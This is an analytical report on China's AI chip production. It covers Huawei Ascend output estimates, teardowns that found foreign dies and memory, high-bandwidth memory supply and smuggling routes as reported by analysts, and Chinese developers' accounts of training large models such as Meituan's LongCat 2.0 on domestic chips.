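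Kessler might have meant only chips with Chinese-made dies, since Huawei was also using up a stock of dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. But Patel and colleagues credit SMIC alone with enough dies for over a million chips in 2025. In the worked example, if memory is unlimited, the yield would have to be about 10%, a third of Mizuho's estimate, for output to be as low as 200,000 chips.

The estimates for Cambricon differ by less, and in the opposite direction. One put its 2025 output at 142,000 accelerators, while IDC counted 116,000 shipped. The gap could exist because Cambricon had finished chips that it had not yet delivered, or because IDC missed some customers.

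Huawei's plans for 2026 grew considerably within a year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that the company wanted to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range, as summarised in Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. The plan included dies already in stock and relied on Huawei's internal yield estimates, according to a copy of the Bloomberg report on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. Since most of these chips contain two dies, 1.6 million dies would make little more than 800,000 chips. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which is also Epoch AI's median estimate.

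Epoch AI's estimate divides the 1.5 million by the memory each chip uses. The last column gives the chips in H100-equivalents, counting a 910C as about 0.8 of an H100 and either version of the 950 as about 0.5.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | mostly stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
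| 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. If Epoch AI is right, they were wrong about the total but close about Chinese-made HBM. They estimated that it would support 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and the table shows 240,000. They were wrong about the total because they had dismissed the alternative to HBM that Huawei chose for half its output. The 950PR appears to use something like LPDDR, the memory in phones and laptops, which CXMT, China's largest memory maker, already produced in large quantities. Huawei also seems to have entered 2026 with more stockpiled HBM than they expected.

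Epoch AI's numbers are also uncertain. The figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from a reported Huawei plan, and Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled memory "highly speculative" because it infers the volume from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue. In April 2026, DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecast that Chinese vendors would ship a total of 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, with Huawei taking more than half of the market. This forecast is consistent with any number of Ascends from about 1.1 million upwards.

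Forecasters' figures are hard to compare because they count different things. DIGITIMES describes its figure of 2.12 million as a 136% increase, which implies about 900,000 in 2025, while IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards that year. DIGITIMES probably leaves out the weaker chips.

### Market share and computing power

IDC counted four million accelerator cards in China in 2025. Nvidia supplied about 2.2 million of them (55%), Chinese companies 41% and AMD 4%. Huawei supplied about half of the Chinese companies' cards. Alibaba's T-Head followed with 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin each shipped 116,000.

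The Taipei research firm TrendForce estimates a much lower foreign share than IDC. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that TrendForce puts foreign suppliers at 34% of China's AI server market in 2025 and forecasts 21% for 2026. It expects Chinese chip suppliers to rise from 46% to 56%, and chips that internet companies design for themselves to rise from 20% to 23%. IDC's foreign share for 2025 is 59%, which is 25 percentage points higher than TrendForce's, and this gap is almost twice the fall that TrendForce expects in 2026. Both firms agree that Chinese suppliers are gaining, but neither set of shares is reliable enough to show how much of the market they have won.

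In late September 2026, the Huawei executive Eric Xu said that Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China. He relied on data that Huawei had obtained and conceded that statistics on Nvidia's share were hard to gather. The Russian hardware site ServerNews reported his remarks in *Глава Huawei* (2026).

The claim is plausible, because Nvidia was allowed to sell hardly anything in China. H200 shipments there had only just begun and made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. But a comparison of sales within China leaves out smuggled Nvidia chips, the ones Chinese companies rent abroad, and the ones they bought in earlier years and still use.

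Huawei's $12 billion revenue target works out to $8,000 per chip if it sells 1.5 million Ascends, which is low for a product line whose most expensive model costs over $37,000. Huawei may have set the target before it raised its prices, or the cheaper 950PR may bring the average down. Huawei may also have expected to sell fewer than 1.5 million chips.

Unit sales are a poor measure of training capacity, partly because chips differ in speed. The 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's worldwide output of 5.9 million chips in 2026 has that of 23 million. Huawei therefore makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much computing power. Huawei's unit output nearly doubles between 2025 and 2026, but its total computing power rises only by about half, because the average chip in 2026 is slower than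 the 910C that dominated 2025.

Chips with the same arithmetic speed can also suit different work. Half of Huawei's 2026 output is the 950PR, which was not designed mainly for training. It is built for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's text before it starts to answer. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little traffic to and from memory, so Huawei could use slower memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, half the 910C's rate. The 950PR has half the 8-bit speed of an H100 or H200 and less than half the memory bandwidth of either, so Tom's Hardware overstates its usefulness for training by placing it between the two.

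H100-equivalents measure theoretical performance. A 910C counts as 0.8 of an H100, but in DeepSeek's inference tests it achieved about 60% of an H100's performance, a result that the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also cites. Epoch AI expects software to widen the gap in practice, because developers have had much longer to tune their programs for Nvidia's chips.

### Supply in late 2026

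Huawei began volume production of the 950 series early in 2026, starting with the 950PR, and was selling the series by the end of the year. The 950DT has the same dies as the 950PR but faster memory, at 4 terabytes per second. "DT" stands for "decode", the stage in which a model generates its answer, and "training".

Huawei split the Ascend 960 into two versions at its annual conference in September 2026, and has brought the training version, the 960DT, forward by nine months (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The 960DT should arrive in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory at 9.6 terabytes per second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The other version, the 960PR, follows in the third quarter, and the 970 in 2028. Huawei says each generation will have twice the computing power of the last, so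 a 960 would be roughly as fast as Nvidia's H100 at 8 bits, more than four years after the H100 began shipping.

Release dates are weak evidence of how many chips are made. When Xu claimed the lead over Nvidia, he also admitted that Huawei lacked the capacity to meet demand even in China, and said this would limit its sales abroad for some time (ServerNews).

Rising prices also suggest that supply is short. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were in short supply. Reuters' sources described a smaller rise of 20% to 50% within two months, depending on the contract, which brought the price of a card to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). They attributed the rise to the cost of HBM. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as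 memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and that MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, another small Chinese chipmaker, made similar increases.

These prices are high for what the chips can do. Epoch AI had assumed that a 950DT cost $20,000 and calculated that Nvidia's B300, at about $40,000, offered 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar. At the 950DT's new price, the B300 offers more than six times as much. Chinese customers are willing to pay so much more, which suggests that many cannot get enough Nvidia chips. Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese products may also be a reason.

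Memory makes up a growing part of the cost. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, cites a Shenzhen broker who told The Information that the price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of the memory, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 within a year. At that price, the four stacks in the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT would cost about $16,000, over 40% of the price of the card, though Huawei may well pay less than grey-market buyers. The same report says that Chinese memory makers cannot supply enough HBM and that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own.

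### Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory

HBM is hard to make because the manufacturer has to thin several memory dies, stack them and connect them through thousands of tiny vertical wires, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. CXMT had shipped very little HBM by September 2025. Patel and colleagues did not expect the lack of restricted tools to stop the company for long. CXMT had stockpiled equipment, could run older machines more slowly at little extra cost, and could still buy the tools for the vertical connections from Japanese suppliers.

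SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2026, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, then 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes CXMT reaches these rates only at the end of each year. It also allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator, so only wafers started by the end of July 2026 can end up in that year's chips. If CXMT expands steadily, multiplying 30,000 by twelve would overestimate the usable wafers about threefold. Epoch AI sets aside a quarter of CXMT's HBM for other Chinese chipmakers and adds a little from XMC, a smaller producer, to reach its estimate of 240,000 950DTs.

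That number may be too high. Downing reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* (late November 2026) that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. The Straits Times likewise describes the 950 series as the first Huawei accelerators with memory designed in-house, but found few details of its production. Parts that Huawei designs may still be made outside China, and only examining the chips could settle where the memory comes from.

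Huawei's designs are becoming more ambitious. In February 2027 its engineers plan to present a custom HBM with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as in the current HBM4 standard (Faisal (2026), in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*). A conference paper is evidence of a working design, but it doesn't show that Huawei can produce the volume it lacks.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese-made HBM, could make about a million H100e a year by 2028, or around 1% of Nvidia's output. That is only slightly more than its estimate of 880,000 for 2026, which includes chips with any kind of memory. Huawei's output could therefore fall in 2027 unless the company finds more foreign memory, builds more chips without HBM, or gets more memory from CXMT than analysts expect.

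### How much training the output could support

A production estimate sets an upper limit on the computing power that new domestic chips can add in a year, but the limit is loose because Chinese output is large compared with any single training run. Pre-training Kimi K3 took about 2.2×10²⁵ FLOP if Moonshot used 35 trillion tokens. At 30% utilisation and 16-bit precision, that would occupy about 12,000 Huawei 910Cs for three months, less than 2% of the 653,000 that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make in 2025. At 10% utilisation, it would occupy about 6% of them.

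So China made enough Ascend chips to train K3 or any other model whose training compute is known. Kessler's figure of 200,000 would also have been enough, although it would have left far fewer chips for everything else. This is not evidence that Moonshot trained K3 on Ascends.

The limit is most useful when applied to the country as a whole. If Chinese developers together used several million H100e in 2026, domestic production could not have supplied most of that compute. What an individual company could train depends on how many chips it received and whether they were together on one fast network, since 12,000 accelerators spread over fifty data centres cannot do the same work as 12,000 on one such network. Some of Huawei's output also goes to telecommunications companies, government projects and a few customers abroad.

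Production figures do not cover how buyers use their chips, and the little that companies have disclosed points mostly to inference. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. According to The Straits Times, DeepSeek will use them to run its models, and leading Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, still train largely on Nvidia chips.

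## Teardowns and the foreign parts inside Chinese chips

Many of Huawei's Ascend chips contain dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, although US rules restrict Huawei's access to both. Production counts include these chips as Chinese. The two explanations for the scale of Chinese training overlap here, because a developer who trains on such a chip relies on both Huawei's design and restricted foreign manufacturing. The most direct evidence of these foreign parts comes from laboratories that take the chips apart.

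### How a laboratory identifies a chip's maker

Technicians read the markings on the package and photograph the bare die to see its layout. They then slice through the die and examine the cut with an electron microscope, which shows individual transistors and wires. The spacing of these features depends on the foundry's manufacturing process, so it helps identify who made the die.

In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) compared a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's newest process, N+3, with a phone chip made on TSMC's N6. Both processes are refinements of 7-nanometre manufacturing. SMIC's ordinary 7-nanometre process is N+2, and some of the N+2 values below are calculated from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report.

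| Feature (nanometres) | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing of transistor gates | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Height of a standard circuit cell | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Wire spacing, lowest layer | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Wire spacing, second layer | 42 | 38 | 57 |

SMIC's process differs most from TSMC's N6 in the second wiring layer, where SMIC fits three wires into the width of two gates and N6 has one wire per gate. But TSMC has used SMIC's ratio on another process, N7+, so a laboratory needs several measurements to tell the two companies' chips apart. A laboratory can also misread a cut through a chip. Ahmad and Wagner thought one cut showed an unusual logic circuit until a chemical analysis revealed that they had sliced through adjacent memory cells. They measured only a handful of cuts and treat their absolute numbers as approximate.

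The Canadian firm TechInsights used the same kind of evidence in 2023 on the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. Identifying features on the die pointed to SMIC as the manufacturer, and the spacing of the gates, fins (the ridges of silicon that carry a transistor's current) and wires suggested a 7-nanometre process. So TechInsights had already credited SMIC with making one important Huawei chip when it opened an Ascend the following year.

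### The TSMC die in the Ascend 910B

Until October 2024, press reports named SMIC as the maker of the Ascend 910B. TechInsights took one apart and found a TSMC die. In *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*, Tom's Hardware doubted the finding because it thought Huawei could not order such a complex design through an intermediary without TSMC noticing.

A Taiwanese official told AFP that TSMC had discovered on 11 October that chips for a "specific customer" had ended up with Huawei (Fortune, 2024). TSMC stopped shipments to that customer and notified the American and Taiwanese authorities. Reuters' sources named the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining equipment. According to Cao (2025), in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B.

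All three companies denied wrongdoing. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei and had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove it, according to the Taipei Times (2024). TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. Huawei said it had not "produced any chips via TSMC" since the United States tightened its rules that year, The Korea Times (2024) reported. TSMC's and Huawei's statements could both be literally true if an intermediary placed the orders. Sophgo's denial is harder to reconcile with the matching chip, although The Korea Times noted that the dies might have reached Huawei through someone else.

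The US government responded first with a letter to TSMC in November 2024, and TSMC then suspended shipments to a wider group of Chinese clients, according to The Express Tribune. In January 2025 the government blacklisted Sophgo, as Verdict reported, and issued the Foundry Rule, which created a list of companies approved for advanced chip production. CSIS expected the rule to shut out Chinese AI chip designers even if they used shell companies, but warned that an approved company might be tempted to pass chips on to Huawei.

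TSMC may also have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more, according to Reuters' sources in April 2025 (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). The rules allow a fine of twice the value of the transactions (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*), and SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo. SemiAnalysis wrote in April 2025 that TSMC "is being fined" $1 billion, but the US government had taken no official action.

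BIS had apparently still not imposed the fine on TSMC by February 2026. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) called the Applied Materials penalty the second-highest in BIS's history. The disk-drive maker Seagate had paid $300 million in 2023 for supplying Huawei, so a TSMC fine above $252 million would have pushed the Applied Materials penalty down to third.

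### How many dies Huawei obtained

The first reports mentioned only "hundreds of thousands of chips" shipped to Sophgo, according to Data Center Dynamics. In March 2025 CSIS reported that government officials had told it TSMC made more than two million 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them. A month later, SemiAnalysis put the number at 2.9 million. The analyst Lennart Heim also estimates about three million, according to 3DTested.

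These figures are compatible, since CSIS gives a minimum. They are hard to check, because CSIS relied on unnamed officials and TSMC has not published its sales to Sophgo. SemiAnalysis's spending estimate of $500 million allows a rough test. If TSMC charged $10,000 a wafer, that would have bought 50,000 wafers, or four million dies at 80 per wafer. To reach CSIS's two million, 50% of the dies would have to work. To reach SemiAnalysis's 2.9 million, about 73% would. CSIS reports that about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when it moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020. TSMC had four more years to improve, and some dies with defects are still usable, so both estimates are plausible, though the lower one is easier to reach.

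Some accounts confuse dies with chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* disputes several technical details in the CSIS study, but its headline refers to two million dies as two million chips. Each 910C needs two dies, so two million dies would make at most one million 910Cs.

Huawei would have struggled to get so many dies in China at the time. CSIS's sources said SMIC was producing 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month in late 2024 and getting about 16 fully working Ascend dies from each. At that rate, replacing two million TSMC dies would have taken SMIC's entire 7-nanometre output for more than six months, and replacing 2.9 million, nine months. SMIC also needed some of that capacity for phone processors. Patel and colleagues conclude that Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the stock from TSMC.

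### The 910C and its memory

TechInsights (2025) said in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the newer 910C. In October it said it had found TSMC dies and parts from Samsung and SK Hynix in multiple samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The Korean parts were HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. Bloomberg reported that one sample had Samsung's memory and another had SK Hynix's.

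TSMC replied that the dies appeared to be the ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making and shipping them. That fits the 910C's design and suggests Huawei was using up old stock. SemiAnalysis had mentioned a rumour that Huawei still received TSMC wafers through another company, but could not verify it.

SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions. Samsung said it followed US export rules and had no business relationship with the companies named in them. Huawei did not respond to Bloomberg, which could not establish when or how Huawei had obtained the memory.

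Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sold to Chinese customers, who passed the memory on to Huawei. This is consistent with Samsung's statement. The US government announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. In those few weeks, Samsung shipped China seven million of the 11.4 million stacks it supplied directly. More than half of China's 13 million foreign stacks therefore arrived after the announcement.

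Buyers also had plenty of warning, because news of the plan leaked in August. CSIS's industry sources said Huawei had stockpiled enough memory for at least a year of planned production, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies. Much of this memory may have been legal to sell to the original buyer, even if Huawei could not have bought it openly. Finding Samsung memory in an Ascend chip therefore does not prove that anyone smuggled it after the ban.

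SemiAnalysis alleges that Chinese buyers found another way to get HBM after the ban took effect. The controls covered HBM sold by itself, but companies could still export it packaged with a processor if the processor was weak enough. According to SemiAnalysis, Samsung's distributor CoAsia sold HBM2E to Faraday, a chip design company, which had it packaged beside a cheap logic die and shipped it to China. Buyers there could melt the solder and recover the memory. SemiAnalysis thinks the makers chose weak, low-temperature solder to make this easy.

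Its evidence includes a jump in CoAsia's revenue in early 2025, just after the controls took effect. The revenue returned to normal after Patel and colleagues exposed the trade, so by September they believed it had stopped. Revenue figures are only indirect evidence, however, and do not show how many stacks Huawei received.

Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and the TSMC dies by about June 2026. The HBM stockpile seems to have lasted longer than they expected, judging by Epoch AI's estimate of what was left for 2026.

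### How much of the Ascend supply used foreign parts

Patel and colleagues' figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to 1.31 million Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs. If all the others were 910Bs, which have one die each, the chips contained 1.97 million dies. CSIS's industry sources said only about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. If the same was true of the 910B, Huawei needed 2.62 million working dies to make them.

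The table compares this requirement with the two estimates of what TSMC supplied. The middle columns show how many 910Cs Huawei could have made if it had used the dies for nothing else.

| Estimate | TSMC dies | 910Cs without losses | 910Cs at 75% | Maximum share of 2024–25 Ascends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2 million | 1 million | 750,000 | 76% |
| Patel and colleagues | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.09 million | 100% |

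TSMC could therefore have supplied the dies for at least three quarters of the Ascends shipped in these two years, and possibly for all of them. The actual share was lower than this maximum if Huawei kept some TSMC dies for 2026. Patel and colleagues also say the shipments included SMIC dies. For every 262,000 SMIC dies that Huawei used in place of TSMC's, the share would fall by ten percentage points. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis still thought the "vast majority" of 910Bs and 910Cs had TSMC dies.

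The case for foreign memory is stronger. The same shipments needed about 7.9 million memory stacks, or 10.5 million with packaging losses, far more than Chinese factories could make. Almost every Ascend chip shipped by September 2025 must therefore have contained foreign memory, even if SMIC made its dies. A developer who trained a model on 910Bs or 910Cs before the end of 2025 was almost certainly using some foreign silicon.

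The foreign share should fall in 2026 because half of that year's Ascend chips need no HBM. Epoch AI estimates that chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM make up about a third of the year's Ascends but 43% of the total computing power of those Ascends.

Other parts of Huawei's AI systems may also come from abroad. A CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 910Cs through a fast network. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC makes the chips for its network switches, on orders from shell companies, and that Huawei has also had a server processor made on TSMC's more advanced 5-nanometre process. If they are right, a laboratory that examines only the 910C would underestimate how much the system depends on foreign manufacturing.

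### Few samples, many chips

SemiAnalysis wrote in April 2025 that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. It did not say how many they had examined. If the sample was ten randomly chosen chips, SMIC dies could still be in up to 26% of all Ascends, at 95% confidence. With five chips, the limit would be 45%.

Teardown samples are not random, because laboratories examine the chips they can get, and several may come from the same batch. Huawei had its TSMC stock before SMIC could produce many working dies, so chips from early batches are more likely than later ones to contain TSMC dies. The 910Cs that TechInsights opened in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what Huawei was shipping at the end of 2026.

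Huawei also uses different suppliers for the same product. Ahmad and Wagner opened 16-gigabyte phones of the same model and found Samsung memory in some and memory from the Chinese company CXMT in others. If they had bought only one phone, they would have missed one of the suppliers.

Even thousands of samples would leave other questions open. Markings can show when a factory packaged a part (week 45 of 2025, for the CXMT memory), but not who sold it to Huawei. A memory stack that a Chinese company bought legally in November 2024 looks the same as one smuggled in a few months later. Teardowns also can't show which models a chip helped to train. The published findings cover only Huawei, so they provide little evidence about Cambricon, T-Head or the smaller makers.

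Future samples may be even harder to generalise from. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Huawei asked prospective customers for its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, to supply their own HBM. Two 960DTs with identical dies could then contain memory from different countries, depending on what each customer could buy.

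## Developers' accounts of training on Chinese chips

Taking a chip apart shows who made its components, but only the developer knows which models it was used to train. Several Chinese companies have announced that they trained models on domestic accelerators. The work they describe ranges from pre-training a model with 1.6 trillion parameters to adjusting an existing one. Few of the announcements name the chip or give enough detail for outsiders to check the claim. The delivery company Meituan has published one of the most detailed accounts of large-scale pre-training.

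### LongCat 2.0

Meituan released LongCat 2.0 on 30 June 2026. In the model card, Meituan writes that the full training run and the deployment rely "entirely on AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work, and a superpod is a group of machines on a very fast shared network. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's engineering notes, adds that pre-training took more than a month on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model because something had gone wrong.

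Meituan did not name the supplier, but the evidence points to Huawei. The company wrote on WeChat that it had used the Huawei Collective Communication Library (HCCL), software for exchanging data between chips, according to Shen's *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 数智前线 reported in *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026) that the whole cluster consisted of Huawei Ascend chips. When Meituan previewed the model in April, sources had already put the number at 50,000 to 60,000 cards, GMT8 Press reported. Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX all confirmed that their hardware supports LongCat 2.0, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026), but this only means that the finished model runs on their chips.

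The type of Ascend is less clear. According to i-SCOOP, each chip had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that this rules out the 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and the 950 series, which has at least 112. They think Meituan used 910Bs, which have 64, or something similar. According to *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, by xyzlabs, the often-repeated claim that Meituan used 50,000 910Cs comes from Chinese media and guesses by online commenters.

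The 910C is still a possibility. It contains two dies with 64 gigabytes of memory each, and engineers sometimes count each die as a separate processor. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, gives the memory of a 910C processor as 64 gigabytes. Meituan's superpods also have up to 48 machines. With eight chips per machine, that makes 384, the number of 910Cs in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. If Meituan counted dies, its 50,000 "chips" could be 25,000 910Cs.

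Whether the chips were 910Bs or 910Cs makes little difference to the arithmetic, because each half of a 910C is similar to a 910B. It affects the number of finished chips Meituan needed more, but even 50,000 would be only about 4% of the 1.31 million Ascends that SemiAnalysis estimated for 2024 and 2025.

### Checking Meituan's figures

LongCat's pre-training took about 1.0×10²⁵ FLOP. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's central estimate is that a cluster of 50,000 chips of the 910B class would need about 33 days for that, or 1.7 million accelerator-days. They assume that the chips run at 30% utilisation and that the cluster makes progress between 40% and 75% of the time, with the rest lost to failures, restarts and delays. If only the lost time varied, the run would take between about four and seven weeks.

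Meituan says in its release announcement that the cluster processed more than a trillion tokens a day once it was running steadily. At that rate, 35 trillion tokens take 35 days, which also fits "more than a month".

At six operations per active parameter per token, a trillion tokens a day comes to about 67 trillion operations per second for each of 50,000 chips. A 910B, or one die of a 910C, has a theoretical speed of about 380 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so Meituan was getting about 18% of the theoretical speed. If the chips were complete 910Cs, the share was about 9%. Both values are low enough to be believable. If Meituan had reported finishing in ten days, it would have needed more than 60% of the 910B's theoretical speed, twice the share Huawei has reported for its own large training run.

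Some of Meituan's other statements are imprecise or contradictory. The model card mentions "millions of accelerator-hours", although 50,000 chips running for 35 days is 42 million. The release announcement gives the training text as more than 30 trillion tokens, while the model card gives more than 35 trillion. Meituan also refers to "tens of thousands" of superpods, but 50,000 chips would fill only about 130 superpods of 384 chips each. These look like wording errors, since the number of chips, the duration and the daily throughput are consistent with one another.

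These figures all come from Meituan. The company has not published the exact duration of the training, the utilisation or the failure rate, and no outsider has audited the cluster. The figures are consistent, which makes the account plausible, but a company could also produce consistent figures by calculating them rather than measuring them.

### Making 50,000 slower chips work together

Meituan's engineering notes are better evidence than its headline numbers, because they describe problems that a developer would meet on this kind of hardware. The first was memory. To fit LongCat onto its chips, Meituan had to divide the work in six ways at once:

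- Data parallelism gives groups of chips different pieces of text to learn from.
- Tensor parallelism splits a single large multiplication across several chips.
- Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers of the model on different chips, which pass their results along like stations on an assembly line.
- Expert parallelism distributes the experts of the mixture-of-experts model.
- Context parallelism cuts a long text into sections. Meituan used it to spread texts of up to a million tokens over more than 512 chips or groups of chips.
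- Embedding parallelism distributes LongCat's table of short word sequences.

The first five are standard. Meituan added the sixth because the table was too large for its chips. It also saved memory by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them later, which requires extra arithmetic.

Splitting the work across chips creates traffic between them. Within a superpod, every machine has a fast connection to every other, while traffic between superpods goes over a slower network. Meituan says that grouping the machines this way raised pre-training throughput by about 30%.

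Failures are the other main problem at this size. If each chip broke down once in five years, a cluster of 50,000 would have a breakdown every 53 minutes on average. Meituan wrote software that detects a fault, removes the affected machines and carries on with the rest. It reports that this cut daily failures by more than 70%, and that other changes improved utilisation by a factor of 1.5. But it gives no starting point for either figure, so readers can't work out how reliable or efficient the cluster became.

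Some faults are harder to notice because the chip keeps running and returns a wrong number. Computers round decimal numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Meituan rewrote many of its basic operations so that they always add numbers in the same order. If the same calculation then gives two different results, the cause must be a fault in the hardware or software.

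According to 数智前线, developers who use Nvidia chips can usually get such operations ready-made. Meituan began working with domestic hardware in 2023 and spent much of the time since then adapting operations and communication software. Training on Chinese chips therefore takes years of engineering as well as extra computing time, and few companies may want to repeat the effort.

LongCat is a competent model, but third-party tests place it near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nemotron 3 Ultra, well below the leading American systems, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. These results are weak evidence about the chips, since a model's quality also depends on its data and training methods. Still, given these scores, LongCat does not prove that anyone has trained a model as good as Kimi K3 on domestic hardware. LongCat's chips were probably not wholly Chinese, because almost every Ascend shipped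 before late 2025 contained foreign memory.

### Smaller models and other chipmakers

Huawei's Pangu Ultra is the other main reference point for large training runs on Ascend. Huawei reported about 30% utilisation on roughly 6,000 chips, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham based their assumption for LongCat on that figure. DeepSeek achieved about a third of the H800's 16-bit speed when it trained V3, so 30% is respectable. But Huawei tuned both the chips and the training software for Pangu Ultra, and a customer may not do as well.

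The speech-technology company iFlytek, an early customer, needed a lot of help to train on Huawei's Ascend chips. It began working with Huawei in 2023, and at the peak more than a thousand engineers worked on the project at iFlytek's headquarters in Hefei, 数智前线 reports. They built a cluster of 10,000 Ascend chips, on which iFlytek trained its Spark models. Spark V3.5 was the first model with over a hundred billion parameters trained on a domestic cluster. iFlytek has since announced a second cluster of about 30,000 Ascend chips.

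Baidu uses chips from its subsidiary Kunlunxin. 数智前线 reports that Baidu switched on a cluster of 34,000 of them in April 2025 and later trained ERNIE 5.1 and other important models on Kunlunxin chips. If so, at least one domestic supplier besides Huawei makes chips that can train a large model. The report does not give ERNIE 5.1's training compute or the number of chips Baidu used to train it.

Other claims concern much smaller models. Zhipu AI trained GLM-Image, an image generator with 16 billion parameters, entirely on domestic chips. Moore Threads and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence used about a thousand Moore Threads chips to train RoboBrain 2.5, a robotics model with 8 billion parameters. Models of this size need far less communication between chips. LongCat has 200 times as many parameters as RoboBrain, so successfully training RoboBrain shows little about training on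 a cluster of tens of thousands of chips.

Cambricon's position in training is weaker. An internet company that buys its chips told 数智前线 that it used them for inference, not for training large models, though some specialised industry models have reportedly been trained on Cambricon hardware. Sales figures alone don't distinguish chips used for inference from those used for training.

### Post-training a trillion-parameter model

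Post-training can also be demanding. *SLAI T-Rex* describes how a Shenzhen team adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's finished V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs. The team wanted to make the model better at operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. They first continued its training on texts about the subject, then fine-tuned it on worked examples. V4-Pro's average score on four tests rose from 70.16% to 77.33%.

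The hardware results are more relevant here. When the team started with openly available training software, the chips reached only 11.67% utilisation. The measurements showed several causes:

- Communication between chips took up 52% of the chips' working time.
- Because each die had only 64 gigabytes of memory, the team had to split single multiplications across four dies, which created much of that traffic.
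- V4-Pro uses sparse attention, which selects only some of the earlier tokens for each new one. Working backwards through this step took 17% of the computing time, but the circuits that do its arithmetic were busy for less than a tenth of it. Most of the time went into fetching scattered pieces of data.
- A single training step launched more than 200,000 small programs on the chips, and many of them mainly moved or converted numbers.

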